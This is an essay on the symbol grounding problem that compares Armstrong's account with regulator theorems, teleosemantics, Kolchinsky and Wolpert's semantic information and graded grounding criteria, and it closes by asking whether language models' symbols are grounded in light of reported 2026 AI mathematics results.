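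Two gaps remain between this result and Armstrong's conclusion. The first is that 0.28 bits is only about 30% of the initial uncertainty. The trader's notes are a poor symbol for rain by Armstrong's definition, though they are as good as they can be given only the evening sky. Even an ideal agent will have badly grounded symbols if its sensors are bad. Armstrong's resourceful person is so hard to fool largely because they can get better observations, by installing more cameras or paying people to watch. Wentworth's theorem takes X as given, so it cannot explain this advantage.

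The other gap is that Wentworth assumes a single fixed relationship between X and S, whereas Armstrong wants the internal variable to follow the feature as circumstances change. If the trader moved to a coast where low cloud burns off by morning, she might keep writing the same notes, but they might carry no information about the rain there. Richens and Everitt's 2024 theorem is closer to Armstrong's idea in this respect, because it applies to agents that make good decisions after many changes to their environment. But it shows what an outsider could work out from those decisions, and does not identify a variable inside the agent.

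### An alarm that is always wrong

Suppose an alarm in the greenhouse sounds on every night without an intruder and stays silent on every night with one. Let S be whether there is an intruder, R whether the alarm sounds, and Z whether the alarm is right, counting a sound as a report of an intruder. If there are intruders on half of all nights, this alarm compares with three others as follows.

| Alarm | Nights on which it is right | Entropy of Z in bits | Information about intruders in bits |
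|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Always wrong | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| Errs at random one night in ten | 90% | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Never sounds | 50% | 1 | 0 |

The alarm that is always wrong gives outcomes with the lowest possible entropy, and R is a function of S, so it is one of the simplest optimal regulators in Conant and Ashby's sense. It also has as much mutual information with intruders as any alarm could have, so it is perfectly grounded in Armstrong's sense. On both measures it ties with the alarm that is always right and beats the one that is right nine nights out of ten, because entropy and mutual information depend only on how reliably one thing goes with another, not on whether the alarm is right.

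Armstrong could reply that the alarm isn't wrong at all. Knowing whether it sounds allows one to predict perfectly whether there is an intruder, which is all his definition asks for. Anyone who lived near the greenhouse for a week would take it for an "all clear" signal. This is a fair reply about information. But it means that one can never convict a signal of error as long as it errs consistently, because one can always relabel it. In 2018 Armstrong had used errors to show the limits of an agent's understanding, and his definition recognises only errors that disturb the correlation. (Philosophers have proposed several theories of what else could make a signal wrong.)

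Replacing entropy with utility solves only part of the problem. If the owner loses money whenever an intruder goes unnoticed, an alarm that sends the guard out on the wrong nights is a bad regulator. Utility therefore gives a standard for calling an *output* wrong, but not a memory. Suppose the trader writes "dry" on her note when the sky is cloudy and "wet" when it is clear, and in the morning buys insurance if the note reads "dry". She makes the same decisions as before, and her notes carry the same information about the rain. Wentworth's theorem determines which observations share a value of M, but not how the regulator encodes those values. It therefore gives no grounds for calling the words on her notes false as she uses them, even though they are false in English.

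### Reading another agent's symbols

In his November 2020 essay *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, Armstrong approached grounding through the problem of reading someone else's symbols. He imagined a detailed encyclopaedia of the world in Linear A, a script from ancient Crete that nobody can read. The book has the same entropy as when people could read it, but it is now useless. A short text in both Linear A and English would be enough to translate the whole encyclopaedia and make it useful again.

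A book of random characters could also have the same entropy. A key could still turn it into a true account of the world, but the key would need to contain all the information in the account. The encyclopaedia needs only a short key because its author and readers already have symbols grounded in the same world. The rule against complicated features in the waterfall example is the same idea. The length of the key separates the always-wrong alarm from the waterfall, because the alarm's key is very short ("reverse it"). By this measure, the always-wrong alarm differs from the always-right one only by that one instruction.

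Armstrong then tried to do without an independent description of the world, arguing that even "human being" has no exact definition in physics. Instead, one agent judges another's symbols against its own. Suppose Alice and Bob each have an estimate of how many people are in a room. Bob considers Alice's symbol *perfectly* grounded if, whatever he has observed, he gives the same probability to her symbol having a given value as to that value being the number of people. If he thinks it 70% likely that her estimate is twelve, he must also think it 70% likely that there are twelve people.

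This is far too strict, as Armstrong said, because it requires Bob to trust Alice's estimate over his own even when he is in the room and she is not. In practice Bob has to work out when Alice is likely to be right, taking into account where she is, how good the light is and whether someone might have put a lifelike robot in the room. Armstrong regarded this as a messy empirical matter of judging another agent's knowledge, accuracy and honesty, which people do all the time. (In the same essay he forecast that GPT models would not greatly exceed human abilities because their symbols are ungrounded.)

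On this account, Bob's interpretation might not correspond to any single symbol Alice has. Suppose she feels fear and disgust together only when she is cold. Bob might treat the combination as one symbol for "cold" and use it to predict the temperature. He would consider it well grounded even if Alice has no concept of cold. Armstrong accepted this consequence, and argued that communication narrows the possibilities. People need others to understand "Run, tiger!" at once, so they converge on roughly the same meanings, at least in typical situations. In 2021 he added that successful communication often involves sharing a whole way of modelling and classifying the world as well as facts, which he thought was why communication can be so difficult.

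Communication could also settle what the always-wrong alarm means. If the guard and the owner have agreed that the guard will come running when it sounds, they have a reason to call it wrong, even if a neighbour has privately learned to read it as "all clear". But that reason depends on an agreement between people who already understand what an intruder is. Harnad had asked how the meaning of a system's symbols could be intrinsic to the system, and neither the alarm's correlation with intruders nor its success as a regulator makes its meaning intrinsic.

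## What a correlation lacks before it counts as meaning

On Armstrong's definition, an internal variable is grounded in a feature of the world if one can predict the feature well from the variable. The regulator theorems yield variables that at least partly meet this definition, such as a memory that separates posteriors or an oscillator that keeps time with the sun. Most philosophers who work on representation think meaning requires more. They disagree about what else it requires, but they often demand that something use the variable and that the variable be able to misrepresent the feature.

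### Models that nothing uses

In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (2024), Thobani argues that the regulator theorems define "model" so loosely that the word covers systems that have no model. His first example is a golfer on a green that slopes so steeply towards the hole that every putt goes in. A putter fixed at 63 degrees then counts as a model of where the hole is, just as the constant regulator in the cellar counted as a model of the weather. This example works only against Conant and Ashby's theorem, because Wonham's abstract principle requires a different controller state for each state of the outside world. Against Wonham, Thobani needs cases in which the controller's state changes.

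One of Thobani's examples is a bicycle with a suspension spring, riding over bumps. The outside world consists of the height of the ground under the front wheel and how much that height is about to change. The spring is the controller, and regulation is perfect while the bicycle is level. Thobani supposes that each change in height is half the one before, until the changes are so small that they stop. Each height compresses the spring by a different amount, so the spring's states match the ground's. All four of Wonham's conditions hold, so the spring counts as an internal model of the ground.

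Thobani gives two reasons for denying that it is one. The bicycle doesn't use the spring's length to work out where the ground is. And the spring matches the ground only because the ground is pushing on it at every moment, so nobody could run the spring ahead of time to find out what the ground will do next. (The example is also a little thin. Regulation is perfect only once the ground is flat, so the rule that the spring shares with the ground at that point is just "stay the same".)

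One could tighten the principle by requiring that the outside world has no effect on the controller while regulation is perfect. Thobani's answer is the rock on the beach. The waves alternate between high and low. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock up the beach, and if it is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed. The rock then stays where it is, but it contains a clock, because it gives off radiation in a regular pattern. Counting the first wave as number 0, the time and the rock's position together determine the height of every wave:

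| | Even-numbered wave | Odd-numbered wave |
|---|---|---|
| Rock on the beach | high | low |
| Rock on the seabed | low | high |

If we group the rock's states by the wave that occurs at the same time, the groups alternate exactly as the waves do, even though only the first wave touched the rock. The rock therefore also contains a model of the waves by the stricter standard.

Thobani thinks that people generally couldn't use a rock like this to predict waves, because they would need an infinitely long list to tell which group each of its states belongs to. That may be true of a complicated sea, but in his own example, anyone who could read the clock could forecast the waves using the four entries above. His better reason for denying that the rock has a model is that the rock does nothing with it.

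Thobani proposes that a model must make predictions that represent variables in the target system, and that an agent must be able to use those predictions to guide its actions. The match between the predictions and the variables must help explain why the agent succeeds. He considers also requiring that a model be able to run offline, cut off from the thing it models, but suspects that complete isolation is too much to ask. Some cognitive scientists will reject the proposal because they don't think models involve representation. On one such reading of Conant and Ashby, the model consists of the regulator's own dynamics, including its actions. Thobani replies that anyone who holds this view needs some other way to exclude the rock.

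Many controllers pass his test. Suppose someone disconnects the thermometer from the air-conditioner that has the oscillator, after the room has settled, so that the error signal always reads zero. The oscillator keeps swinging and cancelling the sun's heat for as long as the two stay in step. The oscillator predicts the heating, and the controller uses the prediction.

Wentworth's M also does fairly well. The regulator no longer has X when Y arrives, so it has to rely on M without access to X. It is also guaranteed to use M, because a minimal memory keeps only distinctions that affect some response. Whether M predicts anything is more doubtful. The trader can write "60%" or "buy only at 0.5" on her note, and the theorem treats the two as equivalent. "60%" is a forecast, but "buy only at 0.5" looks more like an instruction. It is a good instruction only because of the weather, and Thobani's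 criteria don't settle whether that is enough to count as prediction. The theorem guarantees a correlation that the regulator uses, but it doesn't require that the trader could run M forward to next week.

### The disjunction problem

Even when a system uses a signal, that does not explain how the signal could be wrong. Suppose that intruders open the greenhouse door on 40% of nights and the wind opens it on another 10%, and that the alarm sounds every time. The alarm carries 0.61 bits of information about whether there is an intruder, but a full bit about whether there is *an intruder or wind*. If a signal means whatever it correlates with best, the alarm means "intruder or wind" and is right every time it sounds, so we can't say, as we would like to, that it means "intruder" and is wrong on the windy nights.

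The same move works for any symbol. Whatever causes a mistaken use can be added to the list of things the symbol means, so that the use no longer counts as a mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the list. Armstrong's restriction to a set of environments doesn't solve it. On windless nights the alarm does correlate with intruders alone, just as the network's output correlates with cats as long as all the cats are black, but we still need a reason to count only those nights.

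The best-known answer comes from teleological theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that, on these theories, what a mental representation is about depends at least partly on functions. A function here is what something is *for*, as a heart is for pumping blood. A heart that fails to pump still has that function, so functions allow for failure in a way that correlations don't.

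Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan developed two of the leading versions in the 1980s. Tree rings indicate a tree's age, but that is not their function, so they cannot misrepresent it. Dretske argued that a state inside an animal becomes a representation when evolution or learning gives it a function *because* of what it indicates. Suppose a dog has learned to run to the kitchen when it hears a tin being opened, because the sound has always come with food. The brain state that the sound triggers now has the function of indicating food. When someone opens a tin of paint, the state still has that function but fails to perform it, so it is false.

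Millikan looked at how a signal is used after it is sent. *Teleosemantics* (2016) explains her distinction between a signal's producer and its consumer with monkeys' calls. The monkey that calls is the producer, the monkey that responds is the consumer, and the consumer's behaviour determines the conditions under which the call is true. If monkeys that hear the call climb trees, which protects them from leopards but not from eagles, then the call is about leopards, whatever set it off this time.

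### Magnetic bacteria

Some bacteria contain chains of magnetic iron minerals, called magnetosomes, which turn them like compass needles. Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Magnetic Misfits* (2006) reports that in water with too much oxygen, these bacteria swim towards magnetic north in the northern hemisphere and magnetic south in the southern hemisphere. In each hemisphere, this takes them down to water with the oxygen level they prefer.

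*Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, a set of lecture notes, points out that magnetism affects which way the magnetosomes point, but oxygen does not. On an information-based approach, they seem to indicate north, and it is hard to see what use a bacterium has for that. Millikan asks what they do for the organism. They take it out of oxygen-rich water, and natural selection favoured them for that reason, so their content is something like "less oxygen this way".

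Suppose somebody holds a bar magnet over the dish and draws a bacterium up into water that poisons it. Whether its magnetosomes have misrepresented anything depends on what they mean.

| What the magnetosomes mean | With the magnet overhead |
|---|---|
| The magnetic field points this way | true |
| The Earth's magnetic north is this way | false |
| There is less oxygen this way | false |

Correlation alone supports the first row, on which nothing has gone wrong. The main objection to teleological theories, which Jerry Fodor raised in 1990, is that selection gives us no reason to choose a different row. The things named in the three rows almost always occurred together for the ancestors of today's bacteria, so selection would have favoured the same bacteria whichever row we choose. The usual example is a frog that snaps its tongue at small black spots. Nearly every such spot in the ponds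 where frogs evolved was a fly, so one can say that the frog's visual signal is for detecting flies, or food, or small black things.

Millikan replies by asking what has to be true for the consumer's response to do its job. If the field in some pond were reversed, a bacterium that followed it would die, while one that swam towards less oxygen would live. A fly that didn't look black would still feed a frog, but a black pellet would not. So the response needs low oxygen or food to do its job, and the field and the blackness are only ways of finding them. This deals with the first two rows. But the same reasoning tends to push the content towards whatever does the organism good, until the frog is representing nourishment. A scientist who studies frogs' eyes may instead say that they detect small dark moving things.

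*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen attempts to answer the objection and reports a consensus that none is convincing. In the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a philosopher describes being treated as hopelessly naive for suggesting that this line of work had at least made progress.

Researchers at Woods Hole have since described a species of bacteria in New England, called the barbell, that swims *south* in water with high oxygen. Science News' *Polar-opposite bacteria swim south in the north* reported that the discovery cast doubt on a long-standing theory of what the magnetic behaviour accomplishes. If biologists are wrong about what the magnetosomes are for, then on a teleological theory everyone has also been wrong about what the magnetosomes represent. I don't think this counts against the teleological theory, since research should be able to get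 content wrong. But it does mean that nobody can determine the content just by examining the organism as it is today.

Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, argues that teleological theories explain error and unreliable representation better than their rivals, but have the controversial consequence that an organism's history affects the content of its present thoughts. If a perfect copy of a frog had come together by chance a minute ago, it would catch flies as well as the original, but on these theories its states would not represent anything. Millikan accepts this. On a historical account of function, the copy's heart wouldn't have a function either.

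### What a goal adds

Regulation offers a standard of success that doesn't depend on history. A regulator has a goal, whether a set of good outcomes or a utility, so its responses can fail. One can then say that a memory state means whatever must be true for the resulting responses to succeed.

This works well for the trader when the insurance always costs 0.5. Buying leaves her better off only if it rains, and declining only if it stays dry. Her two notes therefore mean "rain" and "no rain", and the note for a clear sky is false one time in five. The wording doesn't matter, so if she buys insurance whenever the note reads "dry", then "dry" on her notes means rain. The result is also sensible for the always-wrong alarm, provided that the guard runs out when it sounds.

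It works less well when the price may be either 0.5 or 0.75. After a hazy evening she buys at 0.5, which pays off if it rains, and declines at 0.75, which pays off if it doesn't. No single fact about the weather makes both responses succeed. The hazy note has to mean something like "a 60% chance of rain". She can't show that to be false on any one morning, only by finding over many mornings that rain follows hazy evenings much more or less often. So the variety of tasks that requires M to hold more information also makes its values less like sentences that are true or false on a given day.

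It also matters whose goal it is. The trader has her own reasons for wanting to save money, but people choose a thermostat's goal. A different goal would give the thermostat's states different contents, just as it would change the beliefs that an observer attributes to it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, object to every theory that starts from an assigned goal, because the information then has meaning for the scientist who assigned the goal and not for the system. They are also unwilling to appeal to natural selection, because they want a definition that covers synthetic organisms and non-living things and doesn't depend on the past. They propose that the goal is the system's continued existence.

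### Information that keeps a system in existence

Kolchinsky and Wolpert call ordinary correlation between a system and its environment *syntactic* information. *Semantic* information is the part that is causally necessary for the system to maintain itself. They make this definition precise in three steps.

The first is a measure of how well the system is surviving, which they call its viability. They use the negative of an entropy:

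$$\text{viability} = -H(\text{system's state at the end of the period})$$

The reason is that living things occupy a minute fraction of the ways their atoms could be arranged. For the bacterium *E. coli*, one estimate puts the fraction at around one in 2 to the power of 46 million. If the system's state is spread widely over the possibilities, it is almost certainly not in one of the few that count as alive. But as Kolchinsky and Wolpert admit, a system can have low entropy without being in any of its viable states. Since a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy, the measure would not register one turning into the other. Conant and Ashby use the same criterion, and it fails in the same way for a room stuck at 5 degrees.

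The second step is to scramble the correlation. Imagine many copies of the system, each in its own surroundings, and shuffle them at random. Every copy is still in a typical state and in a typical place, but its state no longer has anything to do with where it is. Let both versions run for the chosen period and compare them:

$$\text{value of information} = \text{viability}_{\text{actual}} - \text{viability}_{\text{scrambled}}$$

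Shuffling rocks among fields makes almost no difference to how many have crumbled a year later. Shuffling hurricanes around the summer Caribbean makes little difference after an hour, since there is warm sea and cool air wherever they go. But shuffling birds that remember where they hid food in the forest leaves them with memories of somewhere else, and more of them die. This makes the information in the birds' memories valuable, unlike the information in the rocks.

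This gives the value of all the information together without showing which part matters. Suppose that food is in one of two places, and a system knows which, and also has 1,000 bits of information about things that don't affect it. Only 1 of its 1,001 bits does any work. The third step is therefore to scramble partially. Choose a rule φ that merges some states of the environment, and let the system keep only the information about which merged group it is in. With *a* for a state of the system and *w* for a state of the environment,

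$$\hat p(a \mid w) = p(a \mid \phi(w))$$

Some rules for scrambling the correlation between a system and its environment leave the system's viability unchanged. Kolchinsky and Wolpert pick the one that preserves the least mutual information, and they define semantic information as the amount it preserves. Any further scrambling would change the system's viability.

They try this on a simple simulated organism. Food is equally likely to be in any of five places in a row. The organism starts in the middle, knows exactly where the food is, and moves towards it step by step. It eats as soon as it is within one place of the food. If it goes too long without eating, it enters a disordered state of "death", from which its chance of returning is about 1 in 10³⁴.

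Knowing which of five places holds the food takes log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. But if the food is in any of the middle three places, the organism can eat at once, so it doesn't need to tell them apart. Merging them leaves three groups with probabilities 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, and

$$\tfrac25\log_2 5 + \tfrac35\log_2\tfrac53 \approx 1.37 \text{ bits}$$

About 60% of what the organism knows is therefore semantic information. Over five time steps, the information adds 22.1 bits of viability, or about 9.5 bits for each bit the organism holds. The benefit per bit could be far larger in nature. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a hamburger containing a million joules in one of two places. An organism with time to visit only one place gains an average of half a million joules from knowing where the hamburger is. At room temperature, the physical minimum energy needed to acquire that bit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

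All this concerns information the system has at the start. For information it picks up later, such as a bacterium's repeated readings of where food is, they instead scramble the flow from environment to system at every step. *Semantic Information in a Model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) later applied their theory to simulated foragers. University of Rochester's *How do living things use meaningful information to survive?* reports that researchers who applied the theory to a model of living systems found a critical point at which information matters for survival.

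### What survival leaves undetermined

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also define a state's meaning, or semantic content, as the probabilities it gives to the states of the environment once the useless correlations are removed. When the simulated organism is heading for the second place in the row, its state means "the food is in place two, three or four, with equal probability", even though the organism would go to exactly place two. Similarly, the trader writes the same note for low cloud and for a ring round the moon.

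The definition does surprisingly well with magnetic bacteria. Suppose that the water with less oxygen is equally often ahead of a bacterium or behind it, and that iron in the mud reverses the field one time in ten. The bacterium lines up with the field once and swims. The direction it faces carries 1 bit about the field and 0.53 bits about oxygen. If everything except the information about oxygen is scrambled, the bacterium still faces the right way nine times in ten, so its prospects are unchanged. Since 0.53 bits is the smaller amount, oxygen counts as the content under the rule. This matches Millikan's answer without appealing to history. But if the iron never reversed the field, field and oxygen would always go together, no way of merging states could separate them, and the content would be about both.

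Error is more of a problem. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that a system misrepresents the world when the value of its information is negative, as it would be for a mutant bacterium that senses where the food is and swims away. But this value is an average, so it doesn't reveal individual mistakes. A normal bacterium that follows a magnet to its death has made a mistake, even though its information is still valuable on average. The mutant's internal states correlate perfectly with the position of the food, so their content is accurate, and most people would say that the mutant acts badly on good information.

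The content may also not be unique. Suppose a bird knows of two equally good stores of food but has time to reach only one. Scrambling what it knows about one store doesn't change its chances of survival, as long as it still knows about the other. The least information it needs could therefore be about either store, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept both answers.

They have not entirely removed the observer either. The scientist still chooses the viability function, the length of the period, the initial probabilities, and the boundary between the system and its environment. They argue that this is less arbitrary than choosing a utility, because nearly any goal requires the system to go on existing. They suggest picking the boundary, period and probabilities that give the highest score, but leave the details to future work.

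For the regulators in this field, the choice of survival as the goal matters more than any of these. A cold room doesn't harm a thermostat. If we scrambled everything it registers about the room, it would be in the same condition a year later, so by this measure it has no semantic information about temperature. The trader's notes mean something only to the extent that wet market days threaten her life. Kolchinsky and Wolpert found a goal that belongs to the system itself, but most machines built to control things don't have it.

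### Grounding without borrowed meanings

Several of these accounts get help from someone who already understands the world. Taddeo and Floridi, in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*, exclude such help with their "zero semantic commitment condition", under which an agent can neither start with meanings already installed nor get them later from somebody who has them. The agent may have sensors, motors, memory and learning rules, as long as none of these is already semantic. In an earlier survey, they found that all eight proposed solutions they examined, including Harnad's, broke the condition. Wentworth's trader would probably break it too if a designer gave her the rule that connects notes to purchases, because the designer would have had to know what each kind of sky implies about rain.

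Taddeo and Floridi's own solution starts from actions. They imagine a robot in a laboratory, built from two machines. Each kind of movement puts Machine 1 into a particular internal state. These states are coarse, so turning left by 15 degrees and by 30 may produce the same one. Machine 2 has no direct contact with the laboratory. It receives Machine 1's state in an even coarser form, attaches an unused symbol from a stock to it, and stores the pair. When it later receives a similar state, it retrieves the same symbol. At this stage, they say, the symbol's meaning is the internal state, and through that state the symbol names the action. If Machine 2 cannot distinguish left turns from right turns, one symbol covers both and means "turning".

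Taddeo and Floridi tie the robot's symbol to the action of turning left, not to its purpose of avoiding an obstacle. They see leaving out the robot's purposes as an advantage, since a purpose might bring in meaning from outside. This also distinguishes their view from the later Wittgenstein's, on which a bricklayer's "slab" gets its meaning from what he and his assistant do with the word. Wittgenstein's account requires a community that already communicates, while their robot can begin alone.

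Machine 2 still has to learn to use its pairings consistently. For this they suggest Hebb's rule, from neuroscience, which strengthens a connection the more often both its ends are active together. One might object that the rule brings in an outside standard by steering the robot towards rewarding behaviour. They reply with a simulated evolution in which some parts of the environment provide more energy to robots that form stable pairings, so those robots do better there without a programmer supervising them.

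I find the first stage hard to accept as meaning, because nothing in it can go wrong. Taddeo and Floridi say that even a random or incorrect action grounds its symbol in the same way. The state follows from the action and the symbol from the state, so at this point they have only a reliable correlation, and the disjunction problem applies to it in full. Some pairings become better than others only when the environment starts to reward them, which introduces something like success. Taddeo and Floridi could have introduced success earlier. They point out that sunflowers turn towards the sun without any semantic resources, so by their own standard a goal doesn't have to presuppose meaning.

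### Grading instead of deciding

In *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems*, Quigley and Maynard (2026) ask how far a system's symbols are grounded, in which respects, and for which task, rather than whether they are grounded at all. An evaluator first fixes the context, the kind of meaning at issue, the disturbances the system should withstand, and the range of situations to judge it on. One of their examples is a robot that hears "Pick up the red mug to the left of the bowl".

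| Criterion | Question about the robot |
|---|---|
| Authenticity | Does the work of connecting words to things happen inside the robot, and did it acquire that ability itself? |
| Preservation | Do "red", "mug" and "left of" each keep their intended meaning? |
| Faithfulness (correlation) | Does its reading of the whole command match what the speaker meant? |
| Faithfulness (history and cause) | Did it acquire the mechanism responsible because that mechanism brought success, and does it still depend on it? |
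| Robustness | Does its reading shift only slightly in poor light, or when the speaker rephrases the command? |
| Compositionality | Can it cope with "the red mug behind the bowl" if it has never met that phrase? |

Much of this is familiar from older accounts. The correlation test and the robustness test cover roughly what Armstrong measured, and compositionality is what Harnad thought was missing from a device that only emits "horse" at horses. The historical test is close to Dretske's answer to the disjunction problem, with an experiment added. To pass it, some mechanism inside the robot must have arisen through learning or evolution because it improved success, and switching it off must do measurable harm:

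$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{mechanism on}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{mechanism off}) \ge \eta$$

where η is a threshold that the evaluator sets for the task. If the robot picks up the right mug 80% of the time, and 50% of the time without the part of its network that handles spatial relations, the difference is 0.3. Thobani's rock would fail at any threshold above zero, because it has no task to succeed at.

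Each system gets a profile of scores, and different systems can fail different tests. A hand-written logical database preserves and combines the meanings of its terms perfectly because its designers stipulated both, but it fails the historical test for the same reason. It is also brittle, since one typing error can turn "cat" into "car". A robot that learned its words by handling objects does well on the causal and historical tests, but it will do badly with "justice", which isn't an object it can handle.

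The scores do not explain where meaning comes from. In every test except those for causation and robustness, the evaluator compares the system with an intended interpretation that people supplied, or asks who supplied it. Quigley and Maynard say that having such an interpretation as a target does not give the agent meaning, and that their criteria are diagnostic. They also say they don't yet know how to measure distances between some kinds of meaning, such as the social force of a remark. For social force, they tentatively suggest measuring the effort needed to repair the conversation after a misunderstanding.

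## Are the symbols of language models grounded?

Language models learn mostly from text that people have written, by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). They are roughly in the position of someone who has Armstrong's encyclopaedia in Linear A but not the short bilingual text that would let them read it. Whoever wrote the encyclopaedia knew the world, so its patterns carry a great deal of information about the world. It is less clear how much of this information someone with only the encyclopaedia could use.

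Armstrong thought that patterns in text can be evidence of meaning on their own. In *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, he supposes that the unknown word "gavagai" means either "rabbit" or "cooked meal", and that "snark" means "fur". If the two words nearly always appear together, then "gavagai" probably means "rabbit". If nine in ten passages about rabbits mention fur, but only one in ten passages about cooked meals do, then a single passage about gavagai that mentions snark raises the probability of "rabbit" from 50% to 90%.

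This works because the reader already knows what fur is. A reader who knew no Linear A could try to match all the relations in the book against the world, and if the book is long enough, few assignments of meanings would fit. But she knows the world from sources other than the book, while a model trained only on text has no other source. So the encyclopaedia may be full of information that is grounded for us, and a model that learned from it may still mean nothing by its words.

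### Armstrong's forecast

In the same 2020 essay, Armstrong forecast that OpenAI's GPT series of language models would not reach superhuman levels of ability. He compared two ways to predict human writing, using either a full physical model of people and their surroundings or a simplified model, without any hard science, of how people produce text. The GPT models of the time wrote well but weren't plausibly modelling people "from electrons upwards", so he concluded that the simplified model was good enough.

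He argued that nothing pushes training towards the full model as long as a lesser model is good enough. For training to reach the full model, that model would have to predict text significantly better, which he thought possible. Each step towards it would also have to improve prediction enough for training to continue in that direction, which he thought very unlikely. He therefore expected GPT models to level off at or near the best current human ability, with ungrounded symbols.

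The claim that there would be *no* pressure is too strong. Training penalises a model by −log₂ p bits for each token, where p is the probability the model gave it, so any knowledge that helps predict some of the text reduces the penalty. The reduction can be tiny, though. Suppose that one sentence in a million reports the result of an experiment, and that a model that doesn't know the physics gives even odds to two results where a physicist would be certain of the right one. Learning the physics reduces the penalty by 1 bit on that sentence, or a millionth of a bit per sentence on average. The trader whose insurer almost never charged 0.75 had a similarly weak reason to take better notes.

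Predicting a text can be harder than writing it, as Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in 2023, so human ability isn't an obvious limit for a text predictor either. Someone who writes "8,633 = 89 × 97" can choose the two primes first and multiply them. A model given only the text up to the equals sign has to find the factors, which nobody alive could do if the primes were large enough.

So the forecast depended on how strong the pressure would be in practice. Armstrong proposed giving GPT-3 or a successor all the physics papers up to 1904, perhaps leaving out those of Hendrik Lorentz, who had already published many of the equations of special relativity, and seeing whether the model could generate special and general relativity. Armstrong would be "extremely surprised, and mildly terrified" if it did, because he thought it would have to understand physics in a grounded way.

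### The results of 2026

The forecast has not held up well in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the smooth motion of a fluid can break down, open for about 90 years. Quanta Magazine reported that 10,000 AI agents, directed by OpenAI's mathematicians, had found a case in which it does. A formal check in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof, gave mathematicians confidence in the result, though they were still examining it.

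In October OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a release of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that it had given about 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day later because of a sign error in a proof. It revised fourteen more. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, which guarantees their logic but not their novelty. OpenAI warned that some of the others could have problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and the panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted did not endorse the findings.

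In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had developed the proof with the company's model, Claude. *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mint, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code and that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it within a day. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes that such checks establish that the code proves the statement but do not explain the proof. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that in December no human yet fully understood the proof, and the institute that offers a $1 million prize for the problem had not decided whether to award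 it.

Alpöge guided this work for months, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. Even so, systems like these don't seem to be levelling off near human ability, at least in mathematics.

The results count against Armstrong's forecast about ability, but they don't establish that the models' symbols are grounded. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof purely by the form of its symbols, so a system could in principle become superhuman at proofs without any link between its symbols and the physical world. The results may therefore show only that Armstrong was wrong to infer a limit on ability from a lack of grounding.

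Physics would be a better test of that inference, but the evidence there is much thinner, and no tool can check a theory of gravity the way Lean checks a mathematical proof. In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page proposal for a theory of quantum gravity, which he had worked on extensively with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) says that the theory reproduces a known formula for the entropy of black holes and restores Einstein's equations at low energies. It also reports that one physicist pointed to problems that the AI had introduced and that another critic, Peter Woit, called it a publicity stunt.

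### Why the forecast is hard to score

Armstrong was writing about different systems from the ones that produced these results. He said that pressure to develop a better model could come from "reinforcement learning, objective functions, or humans ranking outputs or tweaking the code". Developers have since used reinforcement learning and human rankings on a large scale.

Proofs and programs suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check them, as TechSpot explains in its report on the Navier–Stokes result. A model can make many attempts and learn from the ones that pass. In 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad using only text, without internet or external tools. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, OpenAI had developed the model with recent advances in reinforcement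 learning, so it differs from the text predictor that Armstrong had in mind. Other systems get feedback from tools while they work. Google DeepMind, for example, combined language models with Lean to solve nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Many current models learn from images too.

Armstrong was wrong if his forecast covered the GPT series regardless of how OpenAI trained it. If it covered only systems that predict text, these results don't test it, because the models' developers added the pressure he said was missing. His argument also suggests that adding this pressure should help.

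### Models that have read only old books

The 1904 experiment would avoid part of this problem, but nobody can run it on an ordinary model, because every ordinary model has been trained on text about Einstein. Prompting a model to ignore that text doesn't work. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that prompting leading models to write as if they lived in the past did not produce convincing results. Depending on the model, up to 20% of the texts contained disclaimers, such as a statement that the model was not familiar with something "as of 1914".

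Hiding the names doesn't work either. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a 20-billion-parameter model five pairs of scientific theories, three from the history of science and two invented, and asked which theory in each pair was a reinterpretation. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Pair of theories | With names | Names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Relativity and Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% |
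| Quasicrystals and twinned crystals | 100% | 50% |
| Dark energy and grey dust | 67% | 42% |
| Two invented pairs | 83% | 25% |

Once the names were gone, the model did no better than chance overall, which suggests that it had been recalling the episodes rather than reasoning about them. The exception was relativity, where the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2) is recognisable whatever the variables are called, so relativity is an especially bad subject for testing a modern model.

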